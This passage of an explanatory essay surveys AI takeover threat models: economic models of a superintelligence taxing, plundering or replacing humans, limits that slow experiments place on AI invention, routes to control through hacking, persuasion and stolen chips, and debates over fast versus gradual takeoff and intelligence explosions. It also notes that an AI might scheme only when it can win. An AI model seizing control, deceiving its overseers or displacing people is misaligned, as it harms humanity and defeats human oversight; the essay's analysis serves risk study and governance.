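Thompson therefore removes the rivals from the model. People then have no moves, but they still produce less after losing everything, because they have little reason to work. The same inequality applies, with T as a tax that leaves them enough to carry on. The reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why some autocrats tax their subjects moderately instead of plundering them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against a proposal from some safety researchers to train AIs that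 care only about the near future. Such an AI might be less inclined to seek power, but if it had power anyway, it would be more inclined to plunder.

In the last and bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. It has no future income to protect, so it will steal any surplus it finds. People respond by producing only what they need to live. The superintelligence can then ignore them and use its time elsewhere, which is worth I, or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to mine. It will pay in advance if δE ≥ I. If E is 50 and I is 30, δ must be at least 0.6. Thompson adapts this case from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The model is weak because the superintelligence never makes threats. If it could cut off a town's water until the miners went back to work, it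 would not have to pay them.

| Situation | What the superintelligence does | What protects people | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish it | Buys zinc | Fear of punishment | Punishing costs more than the theft |
| It has rivals | Skims | People can leave | Nobody can leave, the AIs collude, or it is impatient |
| It has no rivals | Taxes | Its interest in future output | It is impatient |
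| It has one chance to take | Pays in advance | People refuse to produce a surplus | It gains more by ignoring them |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail together.

### If human work is no longer worth having

Once governments can no longer punish the superintelligence, people are safe only as long as it wants what they produce. Thompson uses the principle of comparative advantage to defend the assumption that it will. Even if a superintelligence could mine zinc better than people, its time might be better spent designing spacecraft, so it would leave the mining to people.

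Comparative advantage explains why two parties who both exist can gain from dividing up work. It does not guarantee that either party's work is worth the land, food and energy that party uses. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling carts after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping them when their feed cost more than their work was worth.

Thompson was optimistic because a superintelligence would be very patient, but by Thompson's own inequality, great patience is dangerous if the superintelligence can replace people. Suppose, as before, that taxing people yields 40 a year, but that the superintelligence could instead put all of that tax into building robot mines for five years, and from then on earn 80 a year from mines covering the land where people now live. Replacing people is worth 80δ⁵/(1 − δ), which beats taxing them forever if δ⁵ is at least one half, or δ at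 least 0.87. A superintelligence with δ below 0.67 would rob people, one with δ between 0.67 and 0.87 would tax them, and a more patient one would get rid of them.

The result therefore no longer holds once AI can do without human output, unless something else protects people. Thompson thinks a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal, and that if it harmed people as a side effect, for instance by polluting, they might pay it to stop. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But the superintelligence might still want people's land, and paying it would work only if it wanted something people could offer and somebody could enforce the deal.

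### What people would lose under a patient ruler

Thompson asks whether a superintelligence would take everything, which is a narrower question than whether it would take control. In his third case, humans live at the mercy of a ruler they cannot remove. He says the same logic covers slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these raised output. By the definition used here, humans in the third case are already disempowered, even if they are well provided for.

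The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), has more exact words for these losses. He points out that most writing on takeover tries to establish that AIs could seize great power, and that fewer people have asked whether humans would lose theirs as a result. He separates three ways in which they might:

- *Domination* means that AIs hold illegitimate power over people. The word "illegitimate" matters, because a basketball coach has power over a team without disempowering it if the players consent and benefit.
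- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example by finding food, shelter and company.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation, whether through democracy or through the whims of a human dictator.

The humans taxed in Thompson's model are dominated and disenfranchised, but they may not be incapacitated. That depends on how much the superintelligence leaves them, and the model requires only that they have enough to keep working. In his last case, if the superintelligence is too impatient to pay in advance, it leaves people alone, but they live at subsistence, which is close to incapacitation even though no one has conquered them.

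Bales concludes that AI power could lead to human disempowerment in various ways, but that the most radical forms would require AIs to become extremely powerful. He calls the case for expecting such power speculative. Thompson assumes from the start that his superintelligence is stronger than everyone else. An AI that started out weaker would have to acquire that strength, and one common story is that it would quickly invent technologies nobody could match.

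### How slow experiments limit fast thinking

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence alone cannot produce such inventions quickly. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, gives the example of drug development, where making a new molecule takes days to weeks, testing its toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. He also gives the example of Archimedes, who was perhaps as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without centuries of other people's observations and mathematics.

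Luuk models research as a series of tests. At each step, an agent chooses one hypothesis from a pool in which a fraction r would lead to progress. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

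An agent that succeeds with probability π needs 1/π tests on average for each success. If every test takes the same time, a more intelligent agent is faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of

M = π(β_high)/π(β_low) = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

When every hypothesis is productive, r and M are both 1, because choosing well makes no difference. M rises as productive hypotheses become rarer, and it approaches β_high/β_low as r approaches zero, because the terms containing r vanish. This ratio is the most that extra intelligence can speed up the work.

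Luuk gives his superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and his ordinary one a β of 0.1, so the limit is nine. If one hypothesis in 20 is productive, π is 0.905 for the superintelligent agent and 0.145 for the ordinary one, and M is about 6.2. If a project needed ten discoveries in a row and each test took a month, the superintelligent agent would take about 11 months and the ordinary agent almost six years. An agent that never chose wrongly would still need ten months.

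He then simulated agents searching through 100 linked hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most versions added useless hypotheses as distractions, and some added long waits for approval at important points. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. The times below are averages over 100 runs, in units of one digital test.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
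|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent already known, no distractions | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital setting, approvals made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower but the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower. The superintelligent agent wasted so little time on bad hypotheses that waiting for approval took up most of its time. Luuk concludes that governments should worry less about how intelligent an AI is than about what it knows and what it has permission to do.

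The limit of nine is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on his choice of 0.1 as the ordinary agent's β. When he tried a β of 0.009, the limit rose to 100 and the superintelligent agent was about 55 times faster in the physical setting. Nobody has measured β for human scientists. It presumably falls as problems get harder, since people are more likely to guess the cause of a leaking tap than the cause of Alzheimer's disease. Luuk says his limit does not depend on the task's difficulty, but that is true only because he uses the same β for easy and hard problems.

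### Could better data or simulation replace the experiments?

The ten-month minimum in the example also depends on the assumption that each test settles one hypothesis and takes the same time. Luuk calls the fixed time his model's strongest structural commitment. He grants that a better instrument could make all later tests much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out. Building and checking the instrument would still take time, but the AI would only have to do it once.

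Luuk is less troubled that real experiments can inform many hypotheses at once. He says this would only reduce the number of tests by a constant factor, which he thinks his limit already covers. That seems too quick, because his limit compares agents that both test one hypothesis at a time. Even his perfect agent needs a separate test for every discovery, whereas a laboratory can screen 10,000 molecules in one batch. His better argument is that running experiments in parallel cannot shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

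Existing data can also replace new experiments. Finding the shape of a single protein once took months or years of laboratory work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict many protein shapes in minutes because it was trained on structures that biologists had spent decades working out. This supports both sides, since AlphaFold produced an enormous number of new answers without new experiments but needed the data from earlier ones. A superintelligence would make fast progress where the relevant physics is well understood or the data already exist, and slow progress elsewhere. Luuk points out that even a correct theory may have to wait for confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

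Some of the delays in Luuk's field would not apply to a hostile AI. Drug trials take years partly because companies must show that a medicine is safe, and an AI developing a weapon would not have to do that.

### Are the openings digital or physical?

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where the same limit on relative speed applies but a test may take a second instead of a month. The superintelligent agent in the example would then make its ten discoveries in 11 seconds. He accepts that an AI could escalate very fast by breaking into computers or moving money if nothing physical stood in its way. He therefore wants designers to "put physics in the loop", for instance by requiring several people with physical keys to approve any critical action. He admits that companies have a commercial incentive to remove such delays.

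Most of the openings Byrnes lists fall under this exception. Insecure chips and unclaimed profits are digital. Persuasion is only partly digital, but an AI could try thousands of approaches at once and learn within minutes which ones worked. Luuk replies that fooling one person should not be enough if critical decisions require several people, which is a good argument about well-run institutions. New weapons, robots and factories are physical, so his limit matters more for them.

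An AI might therefore gain control by digital means and need physical ones only later, to make its control permanent or to manage without people. Slow experiments would then protect humanity only if people could still resist while the AI ran them. If it had already taken over the computers that governments and armies depend on, it could wait for the results.

Some routes to disempowerment need no discoveries. Luuk represents an agent's real-world competence as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K knowledge and C control, each between 0 and 1. The formula, which he does not mean to be precise, implies that an agent with no control achieves nothing, however intelligent it is, and that an agent with a great deal of control can do great damage with little intelligence. Many rulers of ordinary ability have inherited an autocratic state and ruined it. If people hand AI control of the power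 grid and the financial system, as MIRI's essay predicts, the limit on discovery hardly matters.

The first row of the table above is also worrying. When most of the necessary knowledge already exists, superintelligence less than doubles the speed of the work. Luuk takes this as a sign that intelligence adds little. But if existing knowledge were enough for a takeover, AIs of roughly human ability could carry it out almost as quickly. A takeover would then be easy in the sense that it required little capability beyond the human level.

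### The same bottlenecks, seen from inside the industry

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a similar diagnosis in a post of 22 November 2026. He wrote that the gaps left before AI greatly surpasses humanity in every field "are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). By "plumbing" he seems to mean the infrastructure that connects a model to the work. He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof.

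Know-how, plumbing and experimentation correspond fairly closely to Luuk's knowledge, control and slow tests. But Wang expects AI to overcome these obstacles, vastly outperform the best humans and greatly accelerate research into biology and weapons. His evidence is that developers overcame similar obstacles in coding and cybersecurity over the previous two years. Those are digital fields, where Luuk also expects fast progress. Biology and weapons research depend much more on physical experiments, so success with code is weak evidence about them. AI research falls in between, since its experiments run on computers but the largest need enormous amounts of computing power. Rendall and colleagues report a related doubt among sceptics, who say that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

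Wang's post is the opinion of an executive whose company is trying to build superintelligence, and he doesn't estimate how long the remaining obstacles will last. If he is right that a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back, Luuk's formula implies that each new permission or connection people give AI matters more than before.

### How the assumptions decide the answer

Thompson and Luuk cannot estimate how likely a takeover is, because their models contain no real-world measurements, but they can show which assumptions a conclusion needs. In Thompson's middle two cases, for example, a superintelligence gains less from trading with people than from stealing what little they produce after it has robbed them. In his last case he reverses that order, reasonably, because people living at subsistence have almost nothing worth taking. Without the reversal, the superintelligence would never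 pay in advance. Luuk's simulation code is public, so anyone who thinks human scientists choose their hypotheses less well than he assumes can change one number and get a higher limit.

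## The argument over a sudden takeoff

Luuk's model compares an ordinary agent with a superintelligent one, but it does not cover how the first might become the second or how long that would take. Bostrom's formula divides optimization power (the research effort) by recalcitrance (the difficulty of making progress), so takeoff could be fast because the effort becomes enormous or because progress becomes easy. In the AI 2027 scenario, the effort becomes enormous. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, the reasoning is that recalcitrance is high and rises steeply, but optimization power rises even more steeply as AI systems take over the research. Byrnes instead expects progress to become easy. He thinks today's language models are the wrong kind of AI, and that once somebody finds the right kind, a few people could do the remaining work.

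He estimates that getting from a seemingly irrelevant AI to a superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and says AI 2027 allows millions of person-years for the same gap. A thousand human researchers would need a thousand years to do a million person-years of work, so the AI 2027 route is fast only if something like a million AI researchers do the work. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years without help from AI.

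Outsiders would also get less warning in Byrnes's scenario. A company that automates research on the scale AI 2027 describes needs huge data centres and a great deal of money, so rivals and governments would probably know that something was happening, whereas Byrnes's small team would not need either.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes starts with the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building it must fit in the genome, so the algorithm cannot be very complicated. Neuroscientists have published dozens of theories of how it works, but they contradict one another, and simulations based on them can do very little. He concludes that a learning algorithm far more powerful than those behind language models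 exists and that nobody has found it yet.

Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to pick up new jobs the way people do. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without anyone first redesigning the human brain. Many other forecasters expect that adapting AI to robotics or industrial design will take a lot of research, even if AIs do that research. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI would make this work unnecessary.

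One objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so somebody should have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, though he lists exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that the Riemann Hypothesis might have a short proof even though a million-dollar prize had not produced any proof. This example is weaker if the recent proof by Anthropic's mathematician holds up, because that proof came after companies had invested heavily in the tools that helped to find it.

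The next step concerns computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train the new AI to human level, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP. He expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed:

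2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

That is close to his own guess of a couple of weeks. But the guess rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, and other people who study the brain get much larger numbers. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay by an engineer who thinks foom is possible but unlikely, estimates that matching a human would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on graphics chips, partly because the chips move data in and out of memory slowly. Ten H100s would then need three to 300 years. If the essay is right, the first such system will come from an organisation with thousands of chips rather than a small team in a basement.

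Byrnes thinks little research will remain once the new AI begins to look useful, because he expects it to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating human text, which gives them a great deal of human knowledge at once. He compares the new AI to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn and invented their own sign language, which a language model trained on no grammatical text would not do.

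An AI that learns this way would be worse than language models for most of its development, and nobody outside the field would pay it much attention. By the time it could do valuable work that language models could not, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then make it better than people by giving it more neurons, running it faster, or letting copies of it share what they had learned. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe the brain in detail.

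Byrnes therefore allows between zero and two years for the passage from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run would cross the whole range, perhaps within a week. There would be little reason to sell the AI in the meantime, because it would be cheap to train and any engineer who worked on a product could be making it more intelligent instead. (He doesn't expect this soon. His guess in 2025 was that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.)

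None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky puts too much weight on AIs that are good at AI research, since an AI that good at it will be just as good at everything else. Self-improvement might then shorten the takeoff a little further, but the dangerous part of the takeoff would already have happened.

### What Byrnes makes of recent language models

By early 2026, language models could do hours of programming unaided, and Byrnes admitted that this would probably have surprised him. He stopped saying that language models would plateau. He pointed out that chess programs are still getting better at chess, and that language models may likewise keep getting better at many things without ever matching people at others.

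He thinks language models can't keep building new ideas on other new ideas for as long as it takes. He imagines shutting millions of them in a box for thousands of years, with a simulated world to explore but no new human writing. Humans in much the same position invented mathematics, science and a global economy, but he doesn't think language models would. Most of what a model knows is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it has to keep new discoveries in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can work with at one time.

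Developers could update the weights by training a model on its own discoveries. Byrnes expects that the model would also learn its own mistakes, which would compound and slowly make it worse. Developers could try to prevent this by training the next model only on verified results, such as proofs that a computer has checked or predictions that an experiment has confirmed. It is an open question whether this would work outside mathematics and programming, because checking is much slower in other fields.

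Byrnes also doubts that training by trial and error has changed language models very much. He cites a study in which the original model, given a thousand attempts, could almost always find the answers that the trained model found. Choosing the best of a thousand attempts takes only about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a model learns far more than that from imitating text. He warns that researchers outside the AI companies may not know about the latest methods.

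A language model that spent months developing a new field and kept building on its own results would be stronger evidence against Byrnes than a proof of a famous conjecture. He already allowed that a language model might come up with an important new concept by combining existing knowledge. If language models can develop new fields in this way, progress towards superintelligence may continue along a path that people can already see, and his main reason for expecting a sudden jump would no longer hold. A fast takeoff could still happen by the AI 2027 route.

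In a July 2026 note added to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes answered people who infer a slow takeoff from the history of language models. They point to a long series of improvements that made training many times more efficient. Byrnes thinks this account is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, the gains come from the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation. He does not expect a brain-like AI to depend on them in the same way, or to need the same years of improvements as a result.

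### The gradualist case

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued on economic grounds that progress would be gradual. He said useful abilities come from many separate innovations, most of them small, which firms copy and sell to one another. A project that tried to overtake the world alone would have to outdo everyone else's innovations combined, and would do better by trading with them. This describes most industries well, but the argument would fail if one innovation mattered more than all the others, which is what Byrnes claims about the cortex.

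Christiano also argues from incentives. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and if it is worth a fortune, investors will fund it. He therefore finds it implausible that a project could spend a few hundred million dollars and then take over the world, with nothing nearly as valuable on sale beforehand. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

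This takeoff is slow only compared with a sudden one. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3 percent. Christiano expects an upheaval far larger than the Industrial Revolution, but one that people would see coming. Byrnes expects no such upheaval before superintelligence arrives.

Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's comparison with primates because natural selection was not optimizing for the ability to make technology, so earlier apes did not get steadily better at it. Companies, by contrast, are trying to build useful AI at every stage.

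He also answers the list of ways an AI could surpass people. He argues that developers can already use greater speed, larger size and many copies to make up for a weaker algorithm, so they will have used up those advantages before AI reaches human level. Byrnes replies that for this argument to work, something must slow progress. If every ingredient is easy to add, nothing holds it back, and he can't think of any obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work.

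Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to help the animal or at least do no harm, so the brain's algorithm may contain, say, 20 separate innovations. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that the genome has plenty of room for 20. Researchers who found half of them might have an AI that was useful but very expensive, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and would then spend years looking for the rest. Another commenter compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine from cruder ones that also worked, but someone who takes it apart and copies it piece by piece may have a useless machine until the last piece is in place.

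*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that there is probably no radically better design left to discover, because distant branches of the animal kingdom evolved similar kinds of brain and AI researchers arrived at artificial neural networks. This is a strong argument against Yudkowsky, who thinks the brain is very inefficient. It is weaker against Byrnes, whose position only requires the brain to be much more efficient than a language model.

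The essay also argues that a shortage of chips would slow an AI that tried to improve itself. It put the world's supply at fewer than a million high-end chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If the first human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and its successor needed ten times as much, training the successor would take ten days even if the AI controlled every chip. But the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 could have done that training in about a day, though an AI that controlled only one percent of them would still need three months or more.

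Events since these debates have not clearly favoured either side. Byrnes's critics say that a theory of sudden takeoff gives no reason to expect enormous investment in earlier AI, while the gradual theory predicts it. Ryan Greenblatt thinks the investment that followed should shift the odds towards a slower takeoff by about two to one. But in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky compared forecasts on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 10 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because he also thought it was unlikely.

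### Greenblatt's reply, with numbers

Greenblatt's reply to *Foom & Doom 1* says that even if Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI rather than from language models, its developers will have a weaker and less efficient version first. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much larger cluster of chips will train a system that automates big chunks of AI research. He thinks this holds even if the new AI has a simple core idea. In his view, a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took years to make language models as good as they are.

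Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation. People don't learn by copying trillions of words, but a brain-like AI might do better if it did, and it would then be useful much earlier. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. When someone tells Alice something she doesn't understand, she asks what it means, and he argues that she would learn less if her brain made her repeat it instead. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from others in ways they aren't aware of, and that developers would only need to find some way to use human data, not necessarily the one Byrnes describes.

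Byrnes's comparison with Go may support Greenblatt's argument. Byrnes likened language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new AI to AlphaGo and its successors. The older Go programs were already fairly good. Greenblatt points out that if the comparison holds, language models will be doing a substantial part of human work before the new AI overtakes them, and the world by then will not look much like today's.

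To estimate how long the passage through human ability might take, Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far someone is from the average. He assumes that a skilled Go player is 2 standard deviations above the median player and that the best is 4.5 above it, which is about right for the best of a few hundred thousand people. He calls a program strongly superhuman if it is 3 standard deviations better still, at 7.5. The program therefore has to gain 5.5. If each tenfold increase in computation adds *s* standard deviations, it needs this many times more computation:

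10^(5.5/*s*)

The AlphaGo Zero run described earlier gained about 1.9 standard deviations from 2.7 times as much computation, or more than 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Greenblatt uses a range of 2 to 4 because such timings can mislead. With that range, the formula gives between 24 and 560 times more computation, which he rounds to his estimate of 30 to 300. But he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AIs reach the level of top human experts in general, and at that rate the formula gives nearly 40,000 times more computation.

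He has also suggested that two years of recent AI progress amount to perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. That is about 20-fold a year, so each rate implies a length of time:

| Gain per tenfold increase in computation | Computation needed | Time at 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 standard deviations | 8 times | 8 months |
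| 4 | 24 times | 13 months |
| 2 | 560 times | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 3.5 years |

Greenblatt can imagine the gain rising to between 4 and 6 standard deviations once AI reaches human level, because he thinks a human brain ten times as large might be about 4 standard deviations more intelligent. Nobody can test that, and standard deviations become hard to interpret above 4.5, where there are no people to compare the AI with.

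These times hold only if progress continues at its recent speed. If AIs did the research ten times as fast, 3.5 years would shrink to about four months, and the AI 2027 route would produce a fast takeoff even at Greenblatt's slowest rate.

His slowest rate would not rule out Byrnes's scenario either. If 2 × 10²² FLOP were enough to train the new AI to the level of a skilled human, 38,000 times as much would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025. A large AI company could therefore make the whole improvement in a few months with the chips it already has, provided that the new algorithm kept improving with more computation. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how efficient the new AI will be when it first becomes impressive. Greenblatt thinks it might start out needing 1,000 times as much computation as the brain,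 and that closing that gap would take years of research.

He has put the chance of something close to the original foom scenario at about 3 percent. In this scenario, a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built a powerful AI. He gives about a 10 percent chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AIs can fully automate AI research. These are personal guesses, and he calls the first one unstable, but they leave a lot of room for takeoffs that are neither smooth nor as extreme as the original foom scenario.

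### What the speed would change

Whether one project ends up alone with a superintelligence depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead. Suppose the project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff takes two weeks, it will have a superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff takes two years, the rival will be seven eighths of the way through when the leader finishes. The lead could still be decisive if most of the progress comes in the last three months.

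A lone winner is less certain if training a superintelligence takes few chips. If ten are enough, Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one once they knew how. He expects researchers who publish their results openly to do the crucial work, so several groups might be missing only the last few pieces. The first group to find them would then lead by weeks or less. Byrnes thinks even that lead could be enough to produce a lone winner, because stolen chips would help the AI to steal more.

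Defenders also need time to find and repair insecure computers, train people, and persuade governments to act, and better AI would help with only some of this. In Greenblatt's version, they would have powerful but limited AIs to help them for a year or more. Byrnes thinks that by the time the new AI could do useful safety research, it could build a superintelligence more easily than it could work out how to make one safe. A project with a large lead and very good secrecy might deliberately go slower, but he expects this to gain months at best. In his scenario, defenders would therefore have to rely on defences built before people saw any need for them.

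A slow takeoff would give people time, but they might not use it. The handover that MIRI's essay predicts also takes years, and a society that spent those years putting AI in charge of its power grid could be easier to overpower at the end than at the beginning.

### Does the case for doom need foom?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They say humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", because people could not correct a mistake in an AI that had already defeated them.

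In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Clara Collier objects that this depends on a fast takeoff, which the book hardly defends. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she thinks people will get more than one chance, since they can study each system and apply what they learn to the next. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from a village idiot's intelligence to Einstein's in almost no time, but that it has spent years between the two. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.

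Max Harms, who works on AI safety, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers would know a lot about spacecraft from earlier missions, but if they had time for only one attempt to deflect the asteroid, that attempt would have to succeed. Weaker AIs are like the earlier missions. People can learn a great deal from them, but they get no experience of controlling an AI that could take over the world. A weaker AI might also behave differently, because an AI with no chance of winning has little to gain from scheming.

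Harms also points out that continuous progress can be fast. AI 2027 extrapolated existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion. The book's own takeover story does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A reader noted in the discussion of *More Was Possible* that the fictional AI, Sable, considers improving itself but decides against it because it has not worked out how to ensure that a more intelligent version would keep its goals.

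In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier accepted that "foom" had been the wrong word. She kept the narrower claim that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it.

Harms is right that a first dangerous AI does not require foom. If AI eventually becomes able to take over the world, some system will be the first that can, however smoothly AI improves. Speed affects how much that system resembles the one before it. If the two are nearly the same, methods that worked on the last harmless AI have a good chance of working on the first dangerous one. In the asteroid comparison, the engineers would have deflected a slightly smaller asteroid the month before. Harms thinks the lessons from earlier systems would still not be enough, because the problem is so hard and people have responded poorly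 to the warning signs so far. But that is a separate argument about the difficulty of alignment and the quality of institutions, and it needs its own evidence.

Collier's objection leaves out a drawback of gradual progress, which is that people would have to succeed with every dangerous system, not just the first. If ten successive generations of AI could each take over, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of being misaligned and succeeding, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40 percent. It would be lower if developers learned from each generation, or if aligned generations helped guard against the next.

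Some gradualists go further than Collier and deny that everything will depend on one particular system. They compare AI to a future in which parents can have genetically enhanced children. The enhanced people would slowly come to hold most of the money and the important jobs, and nobody could name the day they took control. On this view, developers can keep correcting AI's faults as it becomes more powerful, as they did with early chatbots that insulted their users. But people can correct these faults only while they are still in charge, and the unenhanced people in the comparison eventually lose control.

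Foom therefore matters less to whether a misaligned superintelligence could take over than to how confident anyone should be that people will fail to prevent it. In an exchange that shows the difference, *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that even someone who doubts parts of the book should see a double-digit chance of ruin if everyone races to build superintelligence. A critic of the book answered that he had been arguing against its claim that ruin is close to certain, not against a 10 percent chance. He also denied believing that everything would be fine as long as progress stayed on its present trend, and said that he too wanted to slow an intelligence explosion.

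## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The AI 2027 route to a fast takeoff, unlike Byrnes's, depends on AIs greatly speeding up AI research. Economists and AI researchers have worked out what such a speed-up would require, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI already does.

### How the feedback grows or fades

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Progress could still slow down, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Forethought, a research organisation, uses a simple model to weigh these two effects. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the first effect could be stronger.

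In the model, A is the quality of the software, measured by how many AI researchers the chips can run, and E is all the research effort that has gone into it so far. In suitable units,

A = E^r

The exponent r measures how well research pays. Doubling A means multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

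2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is greater than 1, this factor is below 1 and growth accelerates. If r is less than 1, the factor is above 1 and growth fades. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes about 11 percent less time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work, so even with twice the workforce it takes about 19 percent more time. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take a little over six years with r at 1.2 and almost 25 years with r at 0.8.

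When r is 1.2, the model produces infinitely many doublings in about nine years. No real technology can do that, so r must fall at some point. The speed of a takeoff depends on how much the software improves before r falls.

### Published estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they acknowledge that their uncertainty ranges include values below 1 and that their data on research effort and its results are very imperfect.

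*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats the estimates as preliminary evidence that years of AI progress could fit into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's model. The paper calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years.

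The result is sensitive to both r and the starting pace. In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), so the software must improve by a factor of 10^(r/(r − 1)) before progress is ten times as fast.

| r | Improvement needed for a tenfold pace | Time if software starts by improving threefold a year | Time if it starts by improving tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,000,000-fold | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
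| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 1.7 years | 10 months |

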